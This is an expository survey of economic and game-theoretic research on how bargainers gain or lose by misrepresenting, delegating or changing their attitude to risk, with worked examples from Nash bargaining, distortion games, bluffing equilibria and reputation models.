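# Feigning, delegating and adopting recklessness to gain in bargaining

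## Risk attitudes and why they matter at the bargaining table

In bargaining, two parties can both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones, and they lose the gain if they reach none. Wage talks, house sales, out-of-court settlements and standoffs between armed states all fit this description. A standard result in economics and game theory is that the party more afraid of ending up with no deal tends to get the worse deal. A bargainer therefore has a reason to look bolder than it is, to send someone bolder in its place, or to become bolder itself, and the other side has a reason to find out how much of the boldness is real.

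### Gambles and sure sums

People differ in the smallest guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Economists describe this difference with a utility function u, which assigns a number to every amount of money w. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, each weighted by its probability. A person who follows expected utility theory picks the option with the highest expected utility.

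For someone with u(w) = w, the ticket has expected utility ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, the same as a sure $50. For someone with u(w) = √w, it has expected utility ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as a sure $25. The second person would swap the ticket for $30, although it pays $50 on average. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Here it is $50 for the first person, $25 for the second, and about $71 for someone with u(w) = w².

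These three people are risk-neutral, risk-averse and risk-loving because their utility functions have different shapes. The square root rises steeply and then flattens, so the first $25 raise it from 0 to 5 and the next $75 add only another 5. Relative to the midpoint payoff, losing the coin toss therefore lowers utility more than winning raises it. Risk-averse people have concave utility curves, which flatten like this one, while risk-loving people have convex curves, which steepen. The usual measure of curvature is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, −u″(w)/u′(w), which is zero for the straight line and 1/(2w) for the square root.

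Utility numbers only describe a person's choices. Doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding seven to each, changes none of their decisions, so comparing one person's 5 with another's is meaningless. Any bargaining theory that uses these utilities must give the same answer whichever scale each side's utilities are on.

### The disagreement point and the Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, built such a theory. He considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, and singled out the outcome in which they do not cooperate. Its value to each side is the disagreement point, written d₁ and d₂. If two people can share $100 only by agreeing on how to split it, the disagreement point is usually zero for both.

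Nash then laid down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, list them in their modern form. No other available deal is better for both sides. If the situation looks the same from both chairs, both sides get the same utility. Changing the scale of someone's utility does not change the deal. And if some deals that the parties would not have chosen drop off the table, the choice stays where it was. Only one rule meets all four conditions. If player 1 gets x out of $100 and player 2 gets the rest, it picks the x that maximises

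[u₁(x) − d₁] × [u₂(100 − x) − d₂],

the product of the two utility gains over disagreement. This deal is the Nash solution.

For two risk-neutral people with nothing to fall back on, the product is x(100 − x), which is 2,500 for an even split, 2,400 for a 60–40 split and 900 for a 90–10 split. The product is largest at the even split, so they share equally. Two people with square-root utility also share equally, because √x × √(100 − x) is the square root of the same expression and peaks at the same place. In this model, being equally cautious doesn't reduce either person's share, but a difference in caution changes the split.

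Two equally risk-loving people are an exception. They too settle on $50 each if only sure splits are possible, but if they can agree on a lottery, they do better to toss a coin for the whole $100, as Volij and Winter point out. With the utility function u(w) = w², each values a sure $50 at 2,500 and the coin toss at 5,000.

Among other idealisations, Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes and preferences. This rules out feigning, which is possible only when the other side has to guess.

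### Why the fearful side concedes

Volij and Winter ask why attitudes to gambles should affect a sure split of $100, which involves no gamble. They report the answer of the economist Alvin Roth, who spoke of "strategic risk". Neither side knows what the other will do, so each attaches some probability to the talks failing. Volij and Winter are not quite satisfied with this answer, because those probabilities appear nowhere in Nash's model.

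Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modelled two parties who alternate offers and have one of two motives to settle, either impatience or the danger that negotiations break down. As either motive becomes very weak, the outcome approaches a Nash solution. In the simpler model of Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each side chooses how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share if there is a deal but makes a deal less likely. In his first example, the chance of breakdown is the sum of the two toughness levels divided by twelve, and the shares are proportional to toughness. Two identical players each choose a level of 3, split the money equally when they agree, and fail to agree half the time. Other versions of the model bring that failure rate close to zero. When one player is more risk-averse than the other, that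 player ends up with less.

The logic is easiest to see in an older idea from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen. Ana and Ben are dividing $100, and each demands $60 and offers the other $40. Ana can take the $40 or hold out for $60 and risk getting nothing. If she is risk-neutral, holding out is worth it as long as the chance of breakdown is below one third, since two thirds of $60 is $40. If she is risk-averse, with square-root utility, she compares √40 ≈ 6.32 with √60 ≈ 7.75, and her limit falls to about 18 percent even though the demands and the money are the same. Zeuthen proposed that whoever has the lower limit makes the next concession.

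This rule leads towards the Nash solution. The side with the lower limit is always the one whose proposal yields the smaller product of utility gains, so each concession moves the talks towards a larger product. Dias and Vetschera (2022) extended this kind of process and proved that, with concave utilities, it converges to a Nash solution, though a lopsided one if the two sides hold different expectations.

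Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, showed that caution leads to worse terms only when it is aversion to gambles that could end in breakdown or something about as bad. They constructed bargainers who are more cautious than a comparison player about every other gamble, yet get better terms than that player against every opponent. Someone who worries about whether a deal brings $70 or $80, but stays fairly calm about getting nothing, can be very tough to bargain with.

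The general result also depends on expected utility theory. When Volij and Winter replaced it with a theory in which people value money linearly and their attitude to risk comes from how they weigh probabilities, risk aversion did not affect the Nash solution between two risk-averse players. Between two risk-lovers, the more risk-loving one did worse.

### Pretending, delegating and becoming

Suppose Ana has square-root utility and Ben has offered her $40. If Ben thinks he faces a risk-neutral opponent who will hold out, he gives in and she gets $60. Otherwise he refuses to concede, and holding out for $60 carries a 25 percent chance that the talks collapse and leave her with nothing. Ana would accept a risk of at most 18 percent, while a risk-neutral person would accept up to 33 percent. She has three ways to exploit this difference in tolerance.

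Ana can pretend to be reckless. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes adversaries who watch and interpret each other, each aware that the other is doing the same, and feigning a risk attitude is a move in that kind of contest. Ben only has to believe her until he signs. Her preferences don't change, and they still determine whether the trick benefited her. If Ben calls her bluff, she can back down and take the $40, provided he still offers it. She therefore risks little by pretending, which gives Ben good reason to be sceptical.

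Bargainers may not always gain by pretending to be bolder than they are. *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* (Osborne, 1985) studies a contest in which two sides make incompatible demands and wait for each other to yield. As one would expect, the more risk-averse types yield earlier. But when players could choose their opening demands, the less risk-averse ones could gain by passing for more risk-averse than they were. Most of the literature still assumes that looking bold is an advantage.

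Ana's second option is to send a representative, Carl, who really is risk-neutral, and give him full authority to settle. Economists call her the principal and him her delegate. If Ben refuses to yield, Carl holds out, because a three-quarters chance of $60 is worth $45 on average and he prefers that to $40. But Ana bears the result, so whether sending him was wise depends on her preferences. To her, that gamble is worth a sure $33.75, less than the $40 Carl turned down. She gains only if Ben yields often enough to make up for the times he does not. For Ben to yield that often, he has to know that Carl is risk-neutral and that Ana cannot overrule Carl by telephone. A contract can sometimes have the same effect as a bold temperament. An agent whose bonus depends on selling a car for $10,000 has a reason to refuse $9,900, even if he is timid.

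Or Ana can become risk-neutral herself through self-modification, a lasting change in her own preferences. Ben must be able to see the change, and it must be permanent or at least outlast the negotiation. If she can change back when the talks look likely to fail, he is still facing the old Ana. The outcome is harder to judge than with Carl. The fair test uses the preferences Ana had when she decided to change, and by those the gamble is again worth $33.75. The new Ana values it at $45 and is glad she refused the $40, but her approval is not evidence that the change was a good idea, because a person could approve of almost any change of taste after undergoing it. Self-modification also has a drawback that delegation lacks. Carl's role ends with the talks, but Ana will make every later decision with her new preferences, including decisions about gambles she would once have refused.

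### What looks like a taste for risk

Ben sees none of this. He sees someone who refuses $40, and several quite different people would do that.

A bargainer may accept a higher risk of breakdown because she has a better fallback. If the cautious Ana would get $20 when the talks fail, the highest breakdown risk she will accept rises from 18 percent to about 43 percent, even though her attitude to risk has not changed. That is more than a risk-neutral person with no fallback would accept. A fallback also improves the terms directly. When two risk-neutral players bargain and one has a $20 fallback, the Nash solution gives that player $60.

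Ana may have more extreme aims. If she owes $60 tonight and any smaller sum is useless to her, she loses nothing by refusing an offer of $40. She behaves like a gambler over dollars, but the cause is what she wants the money for. The line between aims and risk attitude is blurry, however. The game theorist O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, gave the example of an investor whose utility is convex in the interest rate but concave in the wealth that the rate produces after ten years. The same decision is therefore risk-seeking when described in interest rates and risk-averse when described in wealth. A statement about risk attitude needs to specify a resource with meaningful units, such as dollars or square miles. O'Neill complained that the typical aims of states, such as an alliance or a treaty, often have no such units.

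A bargainer who holds out may instead be irrational. She might misjudge the odds of breakdown, or refuse out of fury without weighing them. A risk-lover, by contrast, can calculate perfectly well, and O'Neill remarks that one can call Khrushchev risk-acceptant and Brezhnev risk-averse without implying that either was less rational. The difference matters to the other side because a risk-lover will accept a sufficiently good sure offer, while there may be no such offer for what Rasmusen calls a "bull-headed" opponent, one who never backs down. Leaders who adopt the madman strategy, seeming irrational or reckless so that others believe their threats, tend to blur these categories on purpose.

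The same blurring limits what each kind of evidence can establish. Mathematical models show what follows if the parties have given preferences and beliefs, but not whether real bargainers have them. In a laboratory, experimenters can measure risk attitudes with money lotteries and assign people to conditions at random, but the stakes are small and the odds usually explicit, which is seldom true of the crises that heads of government face. Survey experiments can address larger questions, such as whether people would back down before a leader who seems unstable, but they ask about imaginary events. Historical cases have real stakes but offer almost no way to observe leaders' risk attitudes. Writers on the Suez crisis of 1956 took the British and French intervention as a sign of risk acceptance and Eisenhower's refusal to join as a sign of caution. O'Neill objects that even a timid leader picks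 the uncertain course when its expected utility is higher, so the choice alone establishes neither attitude. With language models, researchers can write a risk attitude into the instructions and run the same negotiation hundreds of times, but they still have to show that the model acts on that attitude and that its behaviour carries over to settings where something is at stake.

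## Theory: what a misreported risk attitude gains when it is believed

Suppose that Ben believes whatever Ana tells him about her attitude to risk. If they are dividing a fixed sum and can agree only on sure splits, a short formula gives how much Ana gains by lying.

### The gain over sure splits

Treat the money as one unit, of which Ana gets x and Ben gets 1 − x, with nothing for either if the talks fail. Let Ana's utility be x^a and Ben's (1 − x)^b. Exponents below 1 mean risk aversion, and exponents above 1 a taste for risk. The Nash solution maximises

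x^a × (1 − x)^b.

The logarithm of this product is a ln x + b ln(1 − x), and its slope is a/x − b/(1 − x). The slope reaches zero where a(1 − x) = bx, so Ana's share is

x = a/(a + b).

With square-root utility (a = ½) against a risk-neutral Ben (b = 1), Ana gets one third, or $33.33 out of $100. If Ben thinks she is risk-neutral too, she gets half. The lie gains her $16.67, all of it from Ben, and carries no risk because talks never fail in this model.

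The pattern holds beyond power functions. For any smooth, concave utility functions that start at zero, the Nash solution makes the ratio u′/u, the slope of the utility curve divided by its height, equal for both sides. This ratio is roughly the chance of ending up with nothing that a person would accept for one more dollar. At an even split of $50 each, Ben, who is risk-neutral, would accept about 2 percent, but Ana only about 1 percent. Both would accept about 1.5 percent when she has $33.33 and he has $66.67, which is the Nash solution.

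Kannai published a version of the general theorem in 1977, and Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved it in 1981. As Rausser and Simon restate it, replacing a bargainer with one who is more risk-averse about every gamble always leaves the opponent better off. This is because bending a utility curve downwards, while keeping it at zero for no money, lowers u′/u at every amount. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the same result for the main alternative to Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the highest utility it could get. Under that rule Ana gets about $38 if she is honest and $50 if she is believed to be risk-neutral.

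### When both sides can lie

Ben can misreport too. Economists study this as a "distortion game". Each side reports a utility function, a rule such as Nash's divides the money as if the reports were true, and each side judges its share by its real preferences.

Crawford and Varian (1979) analysed this game for a single good in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. As Kıbrıs (2002) summarises their result in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, claiming the least risk aversion allowed is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. This follows from the formula, since Ana's share a/(a + b) grows with the a she reports, whatever b Ben reports. If the rules permit only risk-averse and risk-neutral claims, both sides report an exponent of 1 and split the good equally, so an arbitrator would learn nothing about their true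 risk attitudes by asking them.

If Ana and Ben both have square-root utility, they split equally whether both lie or both are honest, but if only one lies, the honest one gets a third. If Ben is truly risk-neutral, he has no useful lie to tell. Ana can claim to be as bold as he is and be believed, so he loses his advantage and gets $50 instead of the $66.67 he would have got if both were honest. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) describes the outcome as biased towards the more risk-averse party, who has more room to misrepresent.

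When bargainers divide several goods, they may be able to misreport their preferences among the goods as well as their risk attitudes. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a wine cellar and a library. If everyone knows how each of them ranks the possible bundles, they can misreport only their risk attitudes, and Kannai showed that the best lie is the least concave utility function that fits the known ranking. If the rankings are private, Ana can also pretend to care less for wine than she does, and no report is best against everything Ben might say.

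For that case, Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considered a market in which Ana and Ben each start with half of everything and trade at posted prices for the best bundle they can afford, with neither allowed more of a good than exists. Sobel showed that the resulting allocation, calculated from their true tastes, is also an equilibrium of the distortion game. Kıbrıs explains that the lies supporting it are claims by each side to value every bundle at its market price, with no taste for variety and no aversion to risk. He also notes that, with two people, any equilibrium in which both make linear claims of this kind leads to such a market allocation, so the division can be efficient even though both sides lie.

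Kıbrıs extended the analysis to people who start with their own possessions and to groups of more than two. For the larger groups, he assumed that everyone prefers a bundle with some of each good to any bundle that lacks one. For public goods, such as a government project over which interest groups bargain, the result can fail without this assumption even when there are only two parties. Kıbrıs constructed an example in which the two parties' lies produce an inefficient outcome, using a bargaining rule whose outcome jumps when the reports change slightly.

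### Claiming to love risk

Crawford and Varian, Sobel, and Kıbrıs all limit the parties to reporting concave utility functions, so nobody can claim to enjoy risk. This limit is reasonable if an arbitrator sets the rules, or if everyone knows that the parties are risk-averse. Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie about her utility function would otherwise stop at risk neutrality.

When Ana and Ben bargain over sure splits, claiming a larger exponent always brings Ana a larger share, so she has no best claim. If Ben is risk-neutral, the formula gives her two thirds for claiming an exponent of 2 and 90 percent for claiming 9.

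The result changes when the two may agree on a lottery, as Nash's theory allows. The figures here follow from his definition, not from a published theorem. Both utilities are scaled so that the whole pie is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. The two-thirds split gives Ana a utility of 4/9, based on the risk attitude Ben believes she has, and gives Ben 1/3, for a product of about 0.15. A coin toss for the whole pie gives each of them ½, for a product of 0.25. No other deal has as high a product, so the coin toss is the Nash solution. Ana's average winnings fall back to $50, which she could have had for certain by claiming to be risk-neutral. With her real square-root utility, the toss is worth only as much to her as a certain $25.

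| What Ana claims to a risk-neutral Ben | What she gets out of $100 | What that is worth to her as a sure sum |
|---|---|---|
| The truth (exponent ½) | $33.33 for certain | $33.33 |
| Risk-neutral (exponent 1) | $50 for certain | $50 |
| Risk-loving (exponent 2), only sure splits allowed | $66.67 for certain | $66.67 |
| Risk-loving (exponent 2), lotteries allowed | An even chance of $100 or nothing | $25 |

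Ana would have done better to tell the truth, and the reason is general. Gómez uses a property of the Nash solution, first applied to distortion games by Sobel, that guarantees each side at least half of its maximum utility by its own report. An honest report therefore always secures a deal at least as good as an even chance of getting everything. Exaggerating further would not help her either. Volij and Winter point out that two risk-loving bargainers who follow expected utility theory get the same even lottery however strongly they love risk.

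If Ben is cautious, the lottery takes a different form, but Ana still has no reason to overclaim. Suppose both have square-root utility and Ana again claims an exponent of 2. By the same method, the Nash solution gives her a three-quarters chance of $88.89 and otherwise nothing. Under her true utility, that gamble is worth exactly $50, which is what she would have received by being honest. If she had claimed to be risk neutral, she would have received a sure $66.67.

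Gómez's own model drops the limits on what people may claim and assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything whenever the reports don't produce a well-behaved bargaining problem. There is then no single best lie, and any sure split that both parties truly like at least as much as the coin toss can be an equilibrium. With square-root Ana and risk-neutral Ben, Ana can get anything from $25 to $50, the amount she gets when only concave reports are allowed. Two extravagant claims can also be an equilibrium, which leaves both parties with the coin toss.

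Timing now matters too. If Ben can commit himself first, he can report a taste for risk so strong that he appears to value the coin toss at $75. Ana's best reply is to report enough caution to fit his claim, which leaves her with $25. A believed claim of recklessness here benefits only the side that makes it first and cannot take it back. The rest of the result comes from Gómez's assumption that each party can fall back on the coin toss.

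### When the agreement is itself a gamble

Many real agreements are risky even if nobody proposes a lottery. Business partners, for example, share profits they cannot predict, and a deal may leave one of them worse off than no deal would have. Roth and Rothblum showed in 1982 that under such conditions a more risk-averse opponent is sometimes worse to bargain with, contrary to the usual rule.

*Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, separates two effects of facing a more cautious opponent. Such an opponent is weaker in bargaining, which helps the other side, but also values a risky venture less, which leaves less to share. The loss exceeds the gain when the venture is very risky, the alternative to a deal is safe, and the other side is also too cautious to take on most of the risk.

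One of their examples uses constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), in which α measures caution and choices among gambles do not depend on wealth. If profits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², two people with coefficients α₁ and α₂ who share the risk efficiently value the venture together at

μ − ½ × [α₁α₂/(α₁ + α₂)] × σ².

Li and colleagues study real changes in risk aversion, but the formula also shows the effect of pretending. Suppose a venture has an average profit of $100,000 and a standard deviation of about $173,000, so that μ is 1 and σ² is 3 in units of $100,000. Ana and Ben both have α = 1 and get nothing without a deal. If both are honest, the venture is worth $25,000 to them together, and each gets the equivalent of a sure $12,500.

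Now Ana claims that her α is only ½. Since she appears better able to bear risk, the Nash solution assigns her two thirds of every profit and loss, and in return she pays Ben a fixed sum of about $7,600. Given her real preferences, two thirds of the venture is worth exactly nothing to her, so the deal leaves her about $7,600 worse off than no deal. The deal's value to Ben rises from $12,500 to about $24,300. Her bluff helps Ben, whom she meant to exploit, because the agreement treats her as someone who minds risk less than she does.

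Caution is again a disadvantage when agreement is riskless and failing to agree is risky. Li and colleagues find that greater risk aversion then always benefits the opponent. A plaintiff choosing between a settlement and a trial is in roughly this position, as is someone negotiating for insurance, who faces the possible loss alone if the talks fail. Kihlstrom and Roth had already shown that a risk-neutral insurer gains when the client is more risk-averse, and Li and colleagues extend the result to a risk-averse insurer.

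In employment contracts with performance pay, a worker's caution can help or hurt the employer. A cautious worker bargains less well but costs more to motivate, because a bonus that depends partly on luck is worth less to them. When output depends little on luck, the worker's weaker bargaining matters more than the added cost, and the employer gains.

### Which fear has to be hidden

Rausser and Simon traced weak bargaining to the fear of breakdown and very poor deals, and call the link between weak bargaining and risk aversion in general "highly fragile". One person is a weaker bargainer than another against a given opponent if the first is more averse to gambles among outcomes no better than the deal the second would get.

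Suppose a bargainer is desperate for some agreement but cares little which, so that the first $10 brings 90 percent of the utility of $100 and each further dollar adds the same small amount. This bargainer is risk-neutral about gambles between $10 and $100, and so less averse to them than square-root Ana. Yet against a risk-neutral Ben, the Nash solution gives this bargainer only $10, while Ana gets $33.33. To gain by pretending, Ana would therefore need to look calm about the talks failing, but she could openly admit that she hates gambling between a good deal and a better one.

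Volij and Winter replace expected utility with Menahem Yaari's theory, in which a risk-averse person values money linearly but might treat a probability p as if it were p², so that an even chance of $100 is worth only $25. That person still values a sure $50 at exactly half as much as a sure $100, so risk aversion doesn't affect how they value sure splits. If impatience is what drives two risk-averse people to settle, neither loses anything by being more risk-averse than the other or gains anything by pretending to be bolder.

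But Volij and Winter also consider bargaining in which each rejected offer carries a fixed chance that the talks end. Each side must then weigh a probability, and the usual disadvantage of caution returns. Someone who treats a probability p as p² behaves in that game like an expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility. Against an opponent who does not distort probabilities, that person's share tends to one third as the chance of breakdown shrinks, the same as in the original formula. Under Yaari's theory, then, hiding one's caution is worthwhile only if there is a real risk that the talks will break down.

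### Markets and insurance, where looking cautious can pay

In some settings people gain by exaggerating their risk aversion. Shaffer (2011), in *Strategic risk aversion*, models traders who buy and sell claims that pay out only if a particular state of the world occurs. Each trader has private information and reports preferences to a market maker, who sets prices and allocations. Traders can't see the prices before they report, and they can't trade again afterwards.

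One numerical example has three equally likely states. A risk-neutral trader can recognise the first but cannot tell the second from the third. If the trader reports risk neutrality, then in either of those two states the market maker puts everything into the claim on the second or the third, whichever offers better value by the trader's own odds. That claim is cheap because other traders know its state will not occur, so the trader ends up with nothing in both states. By reporting a cautious, logarithmic utility function, the trader would consume 1.25 units in the second state and 1.96 in the third, with no change in the first.

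This result assumes that the rest of the market is better informed and that the trader cannot react to the information in prices. Exaggerated caution then helps because spreading one's purchases protects against trading with people who know more. Shaffer shows that it benefits even traders too small to affect prices, so the benefit does not depend on fooling anyone into making a concession. Ana's lie about splitting $100, by contrast, works only by changing what Ben concedes.

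Anthropelos and Boonen (2019), in *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining*, return to direct bargaining, here between an insurer that wants to pass on a risk and a reinsurer. Each firm chooses how risk-averse to appear. If the insurer appears more risk-averse than the reinsurer, the reinsurer takes all of the risk. The premium then lies between the values the two firms claim to place on the risk, at a point set by their bargaining power. The insurer wants to appear less risk-averse so that it pays less, and the reinsurer wants to appear more risk-averse so that it can charge more. But neither can exaggerate so far that the insurer appears the less risk-averse of the two, because then there is no deal.

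Anthropelos and Boonen prove that in every equilibrium that benefits at least one firm, both firms report the same degree of risk aversion, somewhere between their true ones. In their example, the average loss is 1 unit. Given their true risk aversion, the insurer would pay up to about 4.07 to transfer the risk, and the reinsurer would accept as little as 2.54. If both reported honestly and the reinsurer had four fifths of the bargaining power, the premium would be about 3.76. When both firms choose what to report, any premium from 2.54 to 4.07 can be an equilibrium, and bargaining power no longer affects the premium.

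The split of the gain depends instead on who commits first. An insurer that commits first claims the reinsurer's true, lower risk aversion and pays 2.54, which gives it the whole gain from trade. A reinsurer that commits first claims the insurer's higher risk aversion and charges 4.07. The total gain is the same either way. Anthropelos and Boonen assume that the firms always adopt the contract that is efficient for their stated preferences, and with these equilibrium claims that contract still transfers the whole risk to the firm that is truly less risk-averse.

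## Theory: bluffing when recklessness is rare but real

In the previous section, Ana gained from lying because Ben believed whatever she told him. If he knows that a cautious person would claim to be reckless whenever it helped, he learns nothing from the claim alone. The claim can influence him only if some people who make such threats carry them out and bluffers have something to lose.

### A small bluffing game

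Suppose one bargainer in ten is truly reckless. Reckless bargainers always threaten Ben, and they fight if he resists. The other nine are sane, meaning they may threaten him but never fight. Ben loses 1 if he concedes. If he resists, he loses 5 against a reckless opponent and nothing against a bluffer, who backs down. A sane bargainer who makes no threat gets 0, while one who bluffs gains 1 if Ben concedes and loses 1 if he resists.

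Let q be Ben's probability that the person threatening him is reckless. He loses 5q on average if he resists and 1 if he concedes, so he should concede if q is above 1/5.

If every sane person bluffed, a threat would carry no information. Ben's belief would stay at 1/10, he would resist everyone, and every bluffer would lose 1. If no sane person bluffed, Ben would concede to every threat, and any sane person could gain 1 by making one. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing behaviour alone, sane people therefore bluff with some probability b that leaves Ben exactly undecided. By Bayes' rule,

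0.1/(0.1 + 0.9b) = 1/5, so b = 4/9.

Ben's behaviour must in turn leave sane people undecided about bluffing. If he concedes with probability p, a bluff earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is zero when p is one half.

In 100 encounters, then, Ben hears 10 threats from reckless people and 40 from bluffers, and he resists half of each. He calls 20 bluffs and gets into 5 fights. The bluffers' 20 successes and 20 failures cancel out, so they gain nothing on average. But Ben loses 0.5 per encounter, instead of the 0.1 he would lose if only reckless people threatened him.

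Once more than one person in five is reckless, Ben concedes even if every sane person bluffs. Bluffing then always earns 1, and the fights stop.

| Truly reckless | Sane people who bluff | Threats to which Ben concedes | Encounters that end in a fight | Average gain from a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | Half | 0.5% | 0 |
| 10% | 44% | Half | 5% | 0 |
| 19% | 94% | Half | 9.5% | 0 |
| 30% | 100% | All | None | 1 |

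The threshold depends on how much Ben would lose by fighting a reckless opponent. If he stood to lose 20 instead of 5, he would concede whenever he put the chance of facing one above 1/20, and one reckless person in ten would be more than enough to make bluffing worthwhile.

Less obviously, a harsher penalty for a failed bluff makes Ben concede more often. If the penalty were zero, Ben would never concede in equilibrium, because any chance of success would lead every sane person to bluff. If it were 3 instead of 1, sane people would still bluff with probability 4/9, but Ben would concede three-quarters of the time, because bluffing would only then be worth the risk.

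Sane people would do better if they could promise to bluff less. If they bluffed only 40 percent of the time, Ben would think a person who threatened him had about a 22 percent chance of being reckless. He would always concede, and sane people would earn 0.4 on average. But if Ben always conceded, each of them would want to bluff every time, so the promise isn't credible. Ben would do better if he could test his opponents, for instance with a menu of lotteries, instead of guessing.

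### War between two sane leaders

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) applies this reasoning to states. In its introductory example, country A can attack country B or leave it in peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. B gets 1 from surrender, slightly more from an armistice, and 0 from total war. If A is sane, it always chooses the armistice, so if B knew that A was sane, B would retaliate, and A would never attack. If A is "crazy", it always attacks and always chooses total war.

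Suppose that an armistice is worth 1.1 to B and that A has a 1 percent chance of being crazy. Since the armistice is barely better for B than surrender, B will surrender if an attack raises that chance above about 9 percent. A sane A attacks roughly 10 percent of the time, and B retaliates about 91 percent of the time. The probability of war is about 10 percent, ten times the probability that A is crazy. In over 90 percent of these wars, both leaders are sane.

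In the full model either leader may be crazy. After an attack, B proposes a settlement, and if A rejects it, B chooses between an armistice, which ends the conflict as a limited war, and total war. A crazy A always attacks and accepts only a settlement that gives it more than peace would have. A crazy B makes a stingy offer and responds to rejection with total war. Two leaders who each knew the other was sane would stay at peace.

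Acharya and Grillo identify two motives that govern how sane leaders behave. The reputation motive limits how often a sane leader imitates a crazy one, because the imitation stops being believable if she does it too often. The defence motive leads her to resist often enough that the other side doesn't bluff all the time. In the small game, the sane type's 4/9 comes from the reputation motive, and Ben refuses half the threats because of the defence motive. The two motives conflict when a leader becomes less likely to be crazy. She has to imitate craziness less often, but she has more reason to resist because her less fearsome reputation gives her less protection.

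Two sane leaders who act on these motives can end up at war. A attacks in the hope of a generous settlement. B makes the stingy offer that a crazy B would make. A sometimes rejects it, because if A always accepted, B would make stingy offers more often. When A rejects it, they fight until the armistice, although both would have preferred peace.

Whether the madman strategy is profitable depends on what each side believes about the other. When both leaders are very likely to be sane, a sane A gets no more from attacking than from peace. It gains only if its own reputation for craziness passes a threshold and B is probably sane. Below that threshold, seeming somewhat crazier does not help A. If B is probably crazy, a sane A does not attack, since it would expect a stingy offer backed by a real threat of total war. A also does not necessarily gain from resembling a more demanding kind of madman,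 because B concedes less often, even though the prize is larger.

All of this assumes that the two leaders agree on how likely each is to be crazy. The historical record provides evidence of what real adversaries have believed.

### When it pays to look timid

In the small game, raising the penalty for a failed bluff made Ben concede more often. A similar effect explains Osborne's finding that a bold bargainer may want to pass for a cautious one.

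Suppose that Ana and Ben each demand $80 of $100, and that the money shrinks at a steady rate until nothing is left at a deadline. Either can accept the other's terms at any time, which at the start would leave them with $20. If Ana is risk-neutral, waiting through the first hundredth of the period costs her 20 cents, one percent of that $20, while a concession from Ben would bring her an extra $60. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that he concedes in that time is at least a third of one percent. If she had square-root utility, the chance would have to be at least half of one percent.

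In equilibrium each side concedes at a random time, at a rate that makes the other side indifferent between giving in and holding out a little longer. Ben therefore concedes 50% faster if he thinks Ana is cautious. By Osborne's formula, if Ana is risk-neutral and Ben knows it, she can expect $20, the same as if she conceded at once. If he wrongly thinks she is cautious, she can wait until the deadline and collect $26.67 on average. If Ana is cautious, she gains nothing by passing for risk-neutral, because Ben would then concede too slowly to be worth waiting for and she would take the $20 immediately.

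Osborne let two types on each side choose between two opening demands and found no equilibrium in which the demands revealed the types, because the bold would have copied the cautious. The result depends on Ben conceding at exactly the rate that keeps Ana indifferent, although he has no reason to prefer that rate. When both sides came from a single population, Osborne also found the more familiar pattern, in which a bargainer benefits when potential opponents become more risk-averse. He concluded that the effect can go either way, depending on how the negotiation works.

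### Stubborn types

Every type in Osborne's model calculates when to give in. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) adds a small chance that a bargainer is stubborn, always demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. Rational players imitate stubborn ones, which again produces a waiting contest. If both sides can make offers frequently, a player who shows any flexibility soon gives in completely.

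Suppose two parties are dividing $100, each demands $60, and each day of delay reduces the value to both by 1 percent. A party that could accept $40 today loses 40 cents by waiting until tomorrow but gains $20 if the other side yields, so each side must yield with a probability of 2 percent a day to keep the other indifferent between waiting and accepting. Each day without a concession makes both sides look more stubborn. If each side initially has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn, that probability rises to 100 percent after about 115 days, by which time every rational player has conceded. A rational player can expect the equivalent of only $40, which they could have accepted on the first day.

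Now suppose that Ana's chance of being stubborn is 20 percent and Ben's is still 10. In Abreu and Gul's equilibrium, both sides must become certain on the same day that the other is stubborn. Ben therefore gives in at the very start with probability one half, so that if he holds out, his reputation rises to match Ana's. Ana's expected payoff rises to $50. With these equal demands and equal impatience, her gain depends only on the ratio of the two reputations, so it would be the same at 2 percent against 1 percent. In the bluffing game, by contrast, a reputation below one in five brought no gain.

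A greedier demand weakens the person who makes it. If Ana asks for $80, Ben loses little by waiting, because accepting would get him only $20. Even a small chance that she will concede soon then keeps him waiting. Because she rarely concedes, he takes longer to conclude from her silence that she is stubborn. If each has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn and Ben still demands $60, Ana must give in immediately about 68 percent of the time. She still expects only $40, while Ben's expected payoff rises to about $47.

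Abreu and Gul also showed that the delay disappears as stubbornness becomes very rare. In that case, if players can imitate many kinds of stubborn type, their shares depend only on their patience, so a player half as impatient as the other gets two thirds.

In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2025) found that this clear prediction depends on stubborn types being unable to choose their demands. In her model, a stubborn player chooses an opening demand but cannot retreat from it later. One of her examples is Theresa May, who publicly set "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations that she could not have abandoned without political damage at home. When such players are rare, symmetric equilibria can give each side anything from almost nothing to half of the total. When they are very common, the parties either split the total equally at once or reach deadlock and get almost nothing.

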